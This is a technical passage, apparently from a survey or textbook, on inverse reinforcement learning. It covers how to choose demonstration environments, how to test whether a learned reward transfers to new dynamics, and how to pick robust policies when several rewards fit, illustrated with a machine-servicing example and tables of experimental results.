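Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by the loss that the learner expects there. The learner starts with a probability distribution over rewards and updates it after each demonstration. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest expected loss under that distribution. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where even this policy has the highest expected loss:

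$$\max_{\text{environment}}\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[V^{*}(r) - V^{\pi}(r)\big]$$

We can apply this rule to the machine owner. After the source environment, the observer knows that 0.4w − c = 1, where w is the loss from a week with a worn machine and c is the loss from a service. Suppose every w from 0 to 20 is equally likely. If servicing becomes half as effective, it is the better choice only when w is below 5, so any fixed plan risks a loss. If γ rises to 0.9 instead, servicing is better for every w in the range, and the expected loss is zero. An observer following the rule therefore chooses the environment with less effective servicing. The observer doesn't try to resolve uncertainty about the reward that cannot affect the best policy in any available environment, and so needs fewer demonstrations if those are the only environments that matter. If the expected loss reaches zero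 in all of them, the average of the remaining rewards gives an optimal policy in each.

In a maze with three goals and some lava, the learner could move the obstacles between rounds and saw two trajectories per maze. From three mazes it chose, the learner identified all three goals and most of the lava. It identified only the nearest goal when one maze was repeated, and it also missed some goals when the three mazes were random.

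For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier, to several environments. Each learner received 50 trajectories. The table gives the learners' scores in ten new environments, on a scale where 100 is expert performance and 0 is random behaviour.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Behavioural cloning, one environment |
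|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| Half-Cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Choosing environments deliberately helped in the maze and on Swimmer. On Hopper and Half-Cheetah, random choice scored slightly higher, but the differences are within the margin of error. On Swimmer, a cloned policy beat every learned reward because it still worked after the dynamics changed. Observing several environments helped more reliably than choosing them well. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies it has to optimise grows with the square of the number of rounds.

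### Choosing by information

Villin and colleagues (November 2026) gave the first method of this kind with a guarantee on how many demonstrations are needed to learn a transferable reward. They assume a finite set of possible dynamics, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a soft-optimal demonstrator with a known λ.

Their measure of information is the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the reward weights, given for dynamics P by the matrix of second derivatives 𝓗_P. Curvature in a direction is large when a small change to the weights in that direction noticeably changes the demonstrator's behaviour, so a few demonstrations are enough to detect the change. It is zero for changes that don't affect behaviour, such as potential shaping.

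For the machine, raising w by 1 and c by 0.4 changes nothing in the source environment, so the curvature there is zero. The same change makes servicing worse by 0.2 relative to skipping when servicing is half as effective, but better by only 0.05 when γ = 0.9. Information grows with the square of this effect, which is four times as large in the half-effective environment, so for this reason alone a week of watching the owner there gives as much information as 16 weeks in the γ = 0.9 environment. The owner's choices are also closer to even in the half-effective environment, which raises the figure to about 21 weeks.

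The method proceeds as follows.

1. Warm up by observing the demonstrator in each environment on the menu in turn, several times if necessary. The curvature depends on the true reward, so the learner needs a rough estimate before it can compare environments.
2. Fit the reward weights to all the demonstrations so far, and use them to estimate 𝓗_P for every environment.
3. Add up the matrices for the environments already observed, counting repeats. Call the sum 𝓗_k.
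4. For each environment, find the direction v in which it would add the most information relative to what the learner already has:

$$g_k(P) = \max_{v}\; \frac{v^{\top}\mathcal{H}_P\, v}{v^{\top}\mathcal{H}_k\, v}$$

5. Observe the demonstrator in the environment with the largest g_k(P), then return to step 2.

After the warm-up, the transfer loss in each environment is at most proportional to its g_k(P). The current reward therefore has the weakest guarantee in the environment with the largest g_k(P), which is also where observation would reveal the most. Observing that environment reduces g_k there and in any others that depend on the same directions. Unlike environment design, choosing an environment this way needs no extra policy optimisation, because fitting the reward already produces the required policies.

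Villin and colleagues prove that, if the warm-up takes no more than half the budget, the worst transfer loss on the menu is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. N is the total number of demonstrations, d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the menu can reveal, and d_⋆ is a similar quantity that also allows for randomness in the dynamics. This is the same 1/N rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for a single environment. The size of the menu affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner takes turns throughout, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of d_U, because the learner keeps going back to environments that have little left to reveal.

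For dynamics outside the menu, the bound has a second term, which more demonstrations cannot reduce. It comes from reward directions that affect behaviour in the target but that no available environment reveals. If the menu contained only the machine's source environment and the one with more persistent wear, the observer would never learn w. Learning it would then require a new environment or outside knowledge. A later section covers how to choose a policy when neither is available.

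### What active choice gained

Villin and colleagues generated menus of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. In the "uniform" menus, every pair of environments differed by a similar amount, measured by principal angles. In the "uneven" menus, some environments were much more distinctive than others. After 100 demonstrations, they tested the learned rewards on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

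| Method | Uniform menu | Uneven menu |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Taking turns | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Active choice did only slightly better than taking turns on the uniform menus, but on the uneven ones it cut the loss by about a third compared with taking turns, which did hardly better than a cloned policy. Active choice concentrated on the most isolated environment and on those whose rewards transferred best to the others.

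The best results came from skipping the warm-up, although the guarantee depends on it. Spending a third of the budget on a warm-up, as in the table, raised the loss on the menu itself by about 15%. Villin and colleagues suggest that active choice may cover the unexplored directions early on even without a warm-up.

The gain was larger in a second test, which used menus of 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid with three goals. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. Choosing all the mazes in advance did worse than taking turns, although it had been competitive on the random environments. The same reduction in demonstrations is therefore unlikely when the learner can't return to the demonstrator between rounds.

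About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls blocked every goal, and active choice often picked these. A soft-optimal demonstrator who can't reach a goal moves at random in an open maze, but would spend more time on any reachable square that was even slightly better than the others. Random movement therefore shows that all these squares have the same reward, which rules out many rewards that fit the behaviour in solvable mazes. Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, wrote that unsolvable mazes give no information, and their rule avoids them because no policy there can lose much.

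This inference depends heavily on the model of the demonstrator. A strictly optimal demonstrator with nothing to gain could do anything, including standing still. A person who sees that the maze has no exit might well stop and wait, and the learner would infer that they liked that square. It would be worth checking how people behave when no action makes a difference before using such environments with them.

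All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated and exactly soft-optimal, with the same λ the learner assumed. Villin and colleagues show that a slightly wrong λ, or a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task, adds an error proportional to the demonstrator's loss. For a wrong λ, that loss grows with the square of the mismatch, and more demonstrations don't remove the error. The method also needs the dynamics or a simulator of every candidate environment, and it must compute an optimal policy for each. So far it has been tried only on small, discrete problems with linear rewards. Villin and colleagues suggest extending it to neural networks by treating the last hidden layer as the features, but have not tested this.

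## Testing a learned reward before using it

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, the learned reward can be wrong even with well-chosen environments and unlimited data. Some tests for this use only data the observer already has, others need a model of the target environment, and the most demanding require training new policies. It makes sense to run the least demanding tests first.

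### Does any single reward explain the behaviour?

If the rank condition holds, behaviour in two environments with 18 states and 5 actions must meet the 55 conditions counted earlier for a single reward to explain both. A demonstrator who doesn't fit the assumed model will usually violate some of them.

Suppose the machine's owner has a third option, a quick clean, which costs 1 and leaves a 25% chance of wear. In the source environment, servicing and cleaning are each better than skipping by 1, so the owner services the machine in 42% of weeks, cleans it in 42% and skips in 16%. In a second environment, servicing is half as effective and the owner chooses more carelessly, with λ = 2 instead of 1. The owner now services the machine in 19% of weeks, cleans it in 51% and skips in 31%.

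An observer who looks only at servicing and skipping, and assumes λ = 1 throughout, solves 0.4w − c = 1 and 0.2w − c = −0.5. This gives w = 7.5 and c = 2, which fit those choices perfectly even though the true values are 10 and 3. The error shows up when the observer also looks at cleaning. Cleaning and skipping have the same effects in both environments, so under a single reward the owner should clean 2.7 times as often as skip in both, but in the second environment the ratio is only 1.6. With 400 weeks of data from each environment, this gap is about 2.7 standard errors.

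For larger problems, the observer can compare the log-likelihood of the best single reward with that of policies fitted separately to each environment. If the model is right and the data are plentiful, twice the difference should be close to the number of conditions. A much larger value means no single reward explains the behaviour under the assumed model. The comparison can't be used to tell whether the demonstrator model, the dynamics, the discount factor or the assumption of a common reward is wrong.

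A good fit is weaker evidence, because some bad demonstrators always pass the test. Suppose the owner works from habit and doesn't notice that servicing has become less effective. The owner then behaves the same way in both environments, and λ log π, the cloned policy written as a reward, fits this behaviour perfectly, as it would in any number of environments.

### What a wrong demonstrator model does

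In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) examine which errors in the model still lead to an acceptable reward in the source environment. They count a learned reward as acceptable if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, if it also ranks all other policies correctly.

A learner that assumes strictly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error in that assumption. The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust, and leads to the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often, however the mistakes are distributed. The soft-optimal model tolerates less error. The full ranking stays correct only if the error is the wrong temperature mentioned earlier or, for the soft-optimal model, a wrong weight on entropy. Restricting the possible rewards, for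 example to weighted sums of known features, leaves these positive results largely unchanged.

None of this guarantees transfer. Suppose the owner picks the worse action in 10% of weeks, however much worse it is. The observer assumes soft-optimal behaviour with λ = 1, and watches the owner in the source environment and in a second environment where servicing leaves a 10% chance of wear. Servicing is the better action in both, so the owner does it in 90% of weeks in both. The observer solves 0.4w − c = 2.2 and 0.32w − c = 2.2 and concludes that w = 0 and c = −2.2. Under this reward, the optimal action is the right one in both environments. If servicing becomes half as effective, the optimal policy under this reward is still to service every week, which gives a transfer loss of 5.

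Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which the error in the inferred reward could be large but fell as the demonstrator model became more accurate. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistake about which options the demonstrator had can be catastrophic. This is a reason to check that the action set is right before adding detail about human psychology to the demonstrator model.

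### Can behaviour alone separate values from mistakes?

One could try to learn the demonstrator model from the same behaviour as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the result, p(R), and many pairs give the same result:

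- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy, paired with a reward of zero
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for the rest
- the true planner and reward, both reversed, which describes a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is equally bad at getting it

Adding more environments doesn't rule out the last pair, because a machine owner who likes wear, enjoys paying for services and tends to choose the option they like less behaves exactly like the ordinary owner in every environment.

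Preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the true pair either. A very short extra program can generate the policy from any pair that explains the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The first two pairs are among the simplest because they consist of only the policy and a few instructions. A realistic account must specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex. The reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the realistic account has the shortest description.

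Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone cannot establish what counts as a mistake, so the observer also needs *normative assumptions* about this. They are optimistic about finding some, because people often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

Suppose we assume only that the owner does better than halfway between the worst policy and the best, without choosing λ or modeling how the owner makes mistakes. The owner services the machine in 73% of weeks in the source, so servicing must be better than skipping there, which means 0.4w > c. When servicing is half as effective, the owner services it in 27% of weeks, so 0.2w < c. Together these inequalities imply that the owner dislikes both wear and servicing, which rules out the reversed owner. They also show that servicing is worthwhile if it prevents at least 0.4 discounted worn weeks, and not if it prevents 0.2 or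 fewer. Between those values, the inequalities don't determine the right choice.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops this approach for several demonstrators. The observer sets a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and keeps every reward under which all of them are within their limits. Adding a demonstrator is certain to shrink this set of rewards if they visit state-action pairs the others didn't, and do so often enough relative to their limit. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) gives cases where adding a suboptimal expert to an optimal one leaves the set of possible rewards unchanged. A limit that is too strict can also exclude the true reward.

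### When people judge the choice and the learner hears the reward

A wrong model of how people compare behaviour can also spoil a reward learned from their comparisons. The standard model assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens if people instead judge how good each choice was compared with the best one available. In one example, every step has a reward of −1 and both stretches last two steps, so both have a return of −2. One heads straight for the goal, while the other leaves the agent 4 worse off than if it had acted optimally. Most people would presumably prefer the first, but the standard model predicts indifference.

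With such judgements, the learner recovers the *optimal advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the value of the best action in the same state:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s)$$

The optimal advantage function A* is the true reward with potential shaping, where the potential is the optimal value function V* and the average over next states uses the old dynamics. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so an agent that treats A* as a reward can always collect zero and never more. It therefore takes the same actions as an agent with the true reward.

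In the original commute, the connecting train has an advantage of 0, and the direct train has an advantage of −50 − (−41.85) = −8.15. Boarding the second train also has an advantage of 0, because there is no alternative. An agent that uses these advantages as its reward correctly takes the connecting train. If the connection then holds on only half of days, the agent does worse by an average of 3.25 per journey than if it took the direct train, but it keeps taking the connecting route because each step of that route still has a reward of 0.

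The proof that the advantage preserves the optimal policy does not depend on the dynamics or the discount factor. The advantage is therefore safe to optimise in the original environment, but it does not help an agent adapt to new dynamics. As long as the old best actions remain available, the agent will keep taking them, regardless of what they now lead to.

Removing an action is different. In the version of the commute with a 20-minute train and a 40-minute bus at the junction, the direct train has an advantage of −11 and the bus −20. If the railway withdraws the 20-minute train, an agent that plans with these advantages values the connecting route at 0.95 × −20 = −19 and correctly takes the direct train. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the planning and taking the action with the highest advantage, which is simpler and works equally well in the original environment. After the withdrawal,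 that rule would choose the connecting route, which is worth 8 less than the direct train.

One quick check on a learned reward is to compare its maximum over actions across states. If the maximum is the same in every state and the process never ends, the best policy for that reward is the same under any dynamics. For a soft-optimal planner, the quantity to compare is λ log Σ exp(r/λ), summed over the actions. A true reward can have this property, but only if acting well never requires looking ahead. In a task that plainly needs planning, this property suggests that the learner has recovered an advantage or a cloned policy.

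A learned advantage also contains errors, so its maximum is rarely zero everywhere. In undiscounted tasks that can end, these errors can make an agent circle forever to collect small positive rewards, or end the task too early to avoid small negative ones. Knox and colleagues used the sign of the most rewarding loop's total to predict which way of using the learned function would do better. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of those. Adding comparisons that cover the time after a task ends moved the maximum closer to zero and gave a better match with the true optimal behaviour in the original environment. This can't help with new dynamics, because it brings the learned function closer to an exact advantage.

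A learner can instead model people's judgements correctly and search for a reward whose optimal advantages explain them. This requires solving for the optimal behaviour at each step of training. Rewards that differ by averaged potential shaping still have the same advantages, so the learner also needs several environments or an assumption about the reward's form to tell them apart.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

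If the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, researchers can compare it directly with the learned reward. They first convert both to a standard form, because harmless changes such as rescaling can make equivalent rewards look different.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the EPIC distance. It removes potential shaping by computing

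$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

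EPIC draws S and S′ without regard to the dynamics, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that may be impossible. This is deliberate, since those transitions might become possible in the target environment, but a learned reward can be arbitrary on them. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a household robot that teleports across a room. Their distance, DARD, instead draws next states from a model of the environment and assumes that the dynamics will remain similar when the reward is used.

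Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also remove next-state redistribution. One version picks any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and computes

$$C(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s') - V^\pi(s)\big]$$

This is again an advantage, but relative to the fixed policy. The method then divides each standardised reward by its length and measures the distance between the results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves this distance so that it lies between 0 and 1. The method can use the target environment's dynamics and discount factor, and computing V only requires sampling from that environment.

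| Distance | Dynamics used | What a small distance certifies |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | None in the standard form | A limit on transfer loss under any dynamics whose transitions the comparison covers |
| DARD | A model of one environment | Nothing proved |
| STARC | Those of any chosen environment | A limit on the loss in that environment, relative to the range of possible returns |

The next table shows how differently they behave in the machine example. It compares three rewards with the true one (w = 10, c = 3) on transitions generated by random actions. EPIC and DARD agree here because the machine's current condition doesn't affect its condition next week.

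| Learned reward | EPIC and DARD, source | STARC, source | EPIC and DARD, servicing half as effective | STARC, servicing half as effective | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair bill of 8 when an action leaves the machine worn, c = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w = 0, c = −1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 5 |
| w = 16, c = 3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 | 1 | 5 |

STARC is either 0 or 1 in this example because only the comparison between servicing and skipping matters. Measured in the source, it is 0 for the last two rewards because they rank every policy there correctly, so it doesn't reveal that they transfer badly. Measured in the target, it is 1 for both. EPIC shows a difference in the second reward even when measured in the source, but the third reward's EPIC distance is low although its transfer loss is just as large.

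That low distance doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues' theorem, which limits the transfer loss to

$$\frac{16K}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert R\rVert_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here R is the true reward, and K measures how well the comparison covers the transitions the optimal policies will make. If all transitions count equally, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 8 for the machine. With γ = 0.8 and a norm of at least 8, even a distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss is below about 50, while the worst policy in the source environment loses 5.

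A small STARC distance limits how much true reward can be lost by switching to any policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high as the current one. This guarantee covers imperfectly trained policies as well as optimal ones. A large distance guarantees that some such switch loses a lot of true reward, but training might not make that switch, so a large distance doesn't prove that the learned reward's optimal policy is bad.

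Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for STARC, rising to 0.87 with the best choice of norms. In a continuous simulation of a robot arm, STARC ranked the rewards correctly, but its estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for opposite rewards. In large environments, STARC estimates are therefore more useful for ranking rewards than for certifying a single reward.

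DARD's advantage over EPIC appears with learned rewards. On a similar arm task, training on a reward learned from preferences led to a mean return of 33, while training on one fitted directly to reward labels led to 82. When Wulfe and colleagues measured EPIC on random behaviour, it wrongly gave the preference-based reward the smaller distance, 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ranked the two correctly, giving the preference-based reward a distance of 0.064 and the other 0.050. DARD becomes unreliable when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because it then mostly measures noise.

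Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward, but one can still use STARC with the target environment's dynamics to measure the distance between rewards fitted to different halves of the data or by different methods. A large distance shows that at least one of the rewards is wrong in that environment. A small distance is only weak evidence that they are right, because both may share the same mistake.

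### Training a fresh policy

The most direct test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and score that policy under the true reward. Many learning methods train a policy alongside the reward, but that policy's performance is weak evidence of whether the reward works on its own. Gleave and colleagues showed this in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used to test AIRL. The table gives mean returns for that maze and for a second one with the wall moved.

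| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained with the reward | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

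Both AIRL policies did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the rewards AIRL had learned failed even in the same maze. State-only AIRL did much worse here than Fu and colleagues reported, which is another reason to test a learned reward by training a new policy on it rather than rely on the method's published results.

The "Mirage" reward was designed to be wrong in a way that tests could miss. It equals the true reward except near one state far from the goal, where it is higher. On transitions generated by an expert, its EPIC distance from the true reward was almost zero, because the expert never goes near that state. Transitions from a mixture of expert and random behaviour revealed the difference.

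For the same reason, low error on training data need not mean low loss. Suppose a learned reward is exactly right on 99.9% of the transitions in a dataset and 10 too high on the rest. Its average error on the dataset is 0.01. An agent optimising this reward will repeat an overvalued transition at every step if it can, and the average error on the transitions it takes will then be 10. Skalse and colleagues point out that a held-out test set has the same weakness, because optimising the reward changes which transitions occur.

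In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested learned rewards mainly by training new policies on them (retraining). They learned rewards from simulated preferences on the Half-Cheetah running task, varying how long the original policy trained but keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the comparisons involved good behaviour, so the reward probably gave poor guidance to a new policy that started out behaving badly. They found no significant effect of this kind in small gridworlds.

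One test in a gridworld with two rooms compared a single reward network with the average of five. The original policies performed about equally well in both cases. New policies trained on the average always matched or beat the originals, but many trained on a single network ended up earning almost no true reward. Single networks sometimes gave spuriously high rewards in the room that the original policy rarely visited, and averaging reduced these peaks.

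The length of retraining also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed reward and corrects it using preferences. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But when training ran much longer than it had during the correction, performance in glucose monitoring deteriorated. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the correction. That may not be possible if the target environment is harder and needs more training, so the test should include runs longer than the planned one.

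These experiments mostly retrain a policy in the source environment. Passing this test is necessary for transfer but far from sufficient, because every reward that fits soft-optimal behaviour has the right optimal policies in that environment. The 2026 shipping study and Villin and colleagues' experiments, both described earlier, also tested rewards in settings held out of training.

The held-out environments must be ones where the candidate rewards lead to different behavior. If servicing fails 2% of the time in the test environment, a planner with w = 0 still acts correctly, so the test would pass a reward that fails badly when servicing is half as effective. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that swaps B and C. The agent goes to A whenever it can, so the error shows only when A is unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.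 The matrix test and the principal angles can identify informative environments before any training.

Each result needs two comparisons. A policy trained on the true reward in the same environment shows what the training algorithm can achieve, and a cloned policy shows whether the learned reward added anything. If the policy trained on the learned reward does badly, scoring a known good policy under that reward helps identify the cause. If the good policy scores higher, training failed to optimise the reward, and a better algorithm might fix the problem. If the trained policy scores higher, the problem is in the learned reward itself.

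If the true reward is unavailable, the user can ask the demonstrator to judge the new policy's behaviour, or to act in the held-out environment and then compare the demonstrator's choices with those the learned reward predicts. New policies should run in a simulator first, because a reward that fails this test may produce dangerous behaviour.

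## Choosing a policy when several rewards still fit

Sometimes an observer who knows the target environment can't collect more demonstrations, and several rewards still fit. If one policy is optimal there under all of them, the observer can use it. Skalse and colleagues similarly ask whether a data source resolves every difference between rewards that matters for its planned use. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish trivial disagreements between rewards from disastrous ones. They instead calculate how much each choice would lose under every reward that fits.

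We can compare the options on the machine whose servicing becomes half as effective. Suppose three of the rewards that fit the owner's behaviour in the source (0.4w − c = 1) remain, where w is the loss for a worn week and c is the loss for a service. Their values of (w, c) are (0, −1), (10, 3) and (20, 7). In the target, the weekly advantage of servicing over skipping is 0.2w − c, which is 1, −1 and −3 respectively. With γ = 0.8, the discounted totals are 5, −5 and −15. The table gives the transfer loss of three policies.

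| Policy | w = 0 | w = 10 | w = 20 | Worst loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service every week | 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 6.67 |
| Never service | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Service at random in a quarter of weeks | 3.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2.92 |

Most reward-learning methods return an arbitrary reward that fits and plan with it. Here the resulting policy could be to service every week or never, depending on which reward the method returned.

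### Limiting the worst loss

Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \big[V^{*}(r) - V^{\pi}(r)\big]$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of rewards that fit, and both values refer to the target environment. If the owner's machine is serviced with probability p each week, the loss is 5(1 − p) under w = 0 and 15p under w = 20. The two losses are equal at p = 1/4, so the rule leads to the third policy. If the true reward is in 𝓡, the loss cannot exceed 3.75. The observer knows this figure before acting and can look for more information if it is too high.

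Randomising helps because it hedges against two opposite mistakes. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern when choosing medical or social treatments. If a treatment might help or harm, its rule is to randomise, or to compare the largest possible benefit with the largest possible harm if randomising isn't allowed. For the machine, servicing could gain 5 or lose 15, so an owner who wants a fixed plan should never service it.

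Lazzati and Metelli also give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences among the rewards that fit, and returns the midpoint, so the error is at most half the width of the range. For servicing every week against never servicing, the range is −15 to 5, so the estimate is −5 with an error of at most 10. They prove that with finite data, the error stays within ε of this limit with high probability, using a number of samples that grows as 1/ε².

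One test of Rob-ReL used a simulated road with three kinds of object, and the feedback was one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Across the rewards that fit this feedback, the difference between two policies ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated the difference as 0.20, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. An arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes both negative and positive values, so even with the guarantee, the feedback did not establish which policy was better.

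The main objection to the worst-case rule is that it can be too conservative. Servicing in a quarter of weeks is not optimal under any of the three rewards, so the observer is certain to get less than the best achievable return. The choice also depends on the most extreme rewards in the set, however unlikely they are. If w could be as high as 40, the observer would service in one week out of eight.

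A linear program finds the best policy for a short list of rewards, but larger sets are harder. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) cites a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that minimising the worst loss under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case.

### Averaging over the rewards

In a second paper, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for something less conservative. They point out that without limits on the rewards, every policy's worst loss can be infinite. Their alternative minimises the average loss, with a weight p_i on each reward:

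$$\min_{\pi}\; \sum_i p_i\,\big[V^{*}(r_i) - V^{\pi}(r_i)\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the rule is the same as planning with the average reward. This takes no more work than ordinary planning. With equal weights, the average of the three rewards has w = 10 and c = 3, so the owner should never service the machine. This policy has the lowest expected loss if the weights are the right probabilities, but it still loses 5 if w is 0.

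The answer changes easily with the weights. If w = 0 gets 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, the average has w = 3 and c = 0.2, and servicing every week becomes optimal. The answer also depends on each reward's scale, which strictly optimal behaviour doesn't reveal. Such behaviour can't distinguish w = 0 and c = −1 from w = 0 and c = −10, but with equal weights, replacing the first reward with the second also makes servicing every week optimal.

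Giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 looks neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it favours some demonstrated policies over others. They instead spread the weight evenly over a set of rewards defined by limits on the value and advantage functions. In the source environment, every policy that the demonstrator could show then gets the same total weight, provided that no action in a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy is too rare. The average reward, which they call the *centroid*, has a simple formula for each type of demonstrator:

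- strictly optimal: 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other, in the states that the demonstrator visits
- soft-optimal: log π(a|s)
- Boltzmann-rational: log π(a|s) minus the logarithm of the highest action probability in that state

The second formula is the cloned policy written as a reward. Soft-optimal behaviour leaves one number v(s) free in each state. The set of rewards is symmetric in v and −v, so these numbers average to zero and only the log π term is left. In the machine example, an owner who likes wear gets as much weight as one who dislikes it just as strongly, and the average reward has w = 0 and c = −1. Planning with this reward means servicing every week, the opposite of the policy we got from the average of our three rewards.

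Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid is optimal for the true reward in the source environment, and that demonstrations alone are enough to estimate the centroid. They tested the method on 10 × 10 grids where the target environment reversed the direction of every movement. The resulting policies mostly repeated the demonstrated actions, much like policies designed to match how often the expert visited each state and took each action. Repeating those actions makes sense if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if the expert was trying to reach a place that now lies in the other direction. We have no reason to think that owners like wear as often as they dislike it, so we would do better to use weights based on what we know about owners.

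### Staying close to a familiar policy

A Bayesian approach makes those weights explicit. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply it to a reward that a designer has written by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, because it presumably led to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. If θ lists the true weights on the features of a trajectory, the posterior probability is

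$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(\theta)}\; P(\theta)$$

where θ̃ is the designer's choice of weights, φ̃ is the average of the features that result from optimising θ̃ in the training environment, β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and P(θ) is the prior. Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over the other rewards that the designer could have written. If the training environment contains no lava, every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, so the posterior for that weight is as wide as the prior.

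Planning with the average reward would ignore this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of rewards and choose the behaviour whose worst reward within the sample is highest. The zero point of a reward is arbitrary, so they first compare each reward with a reference. For policies, the rule becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_i\; \big[V^{\pi}(r_i) - V^{\text{ref}}(r_i)\big]$$

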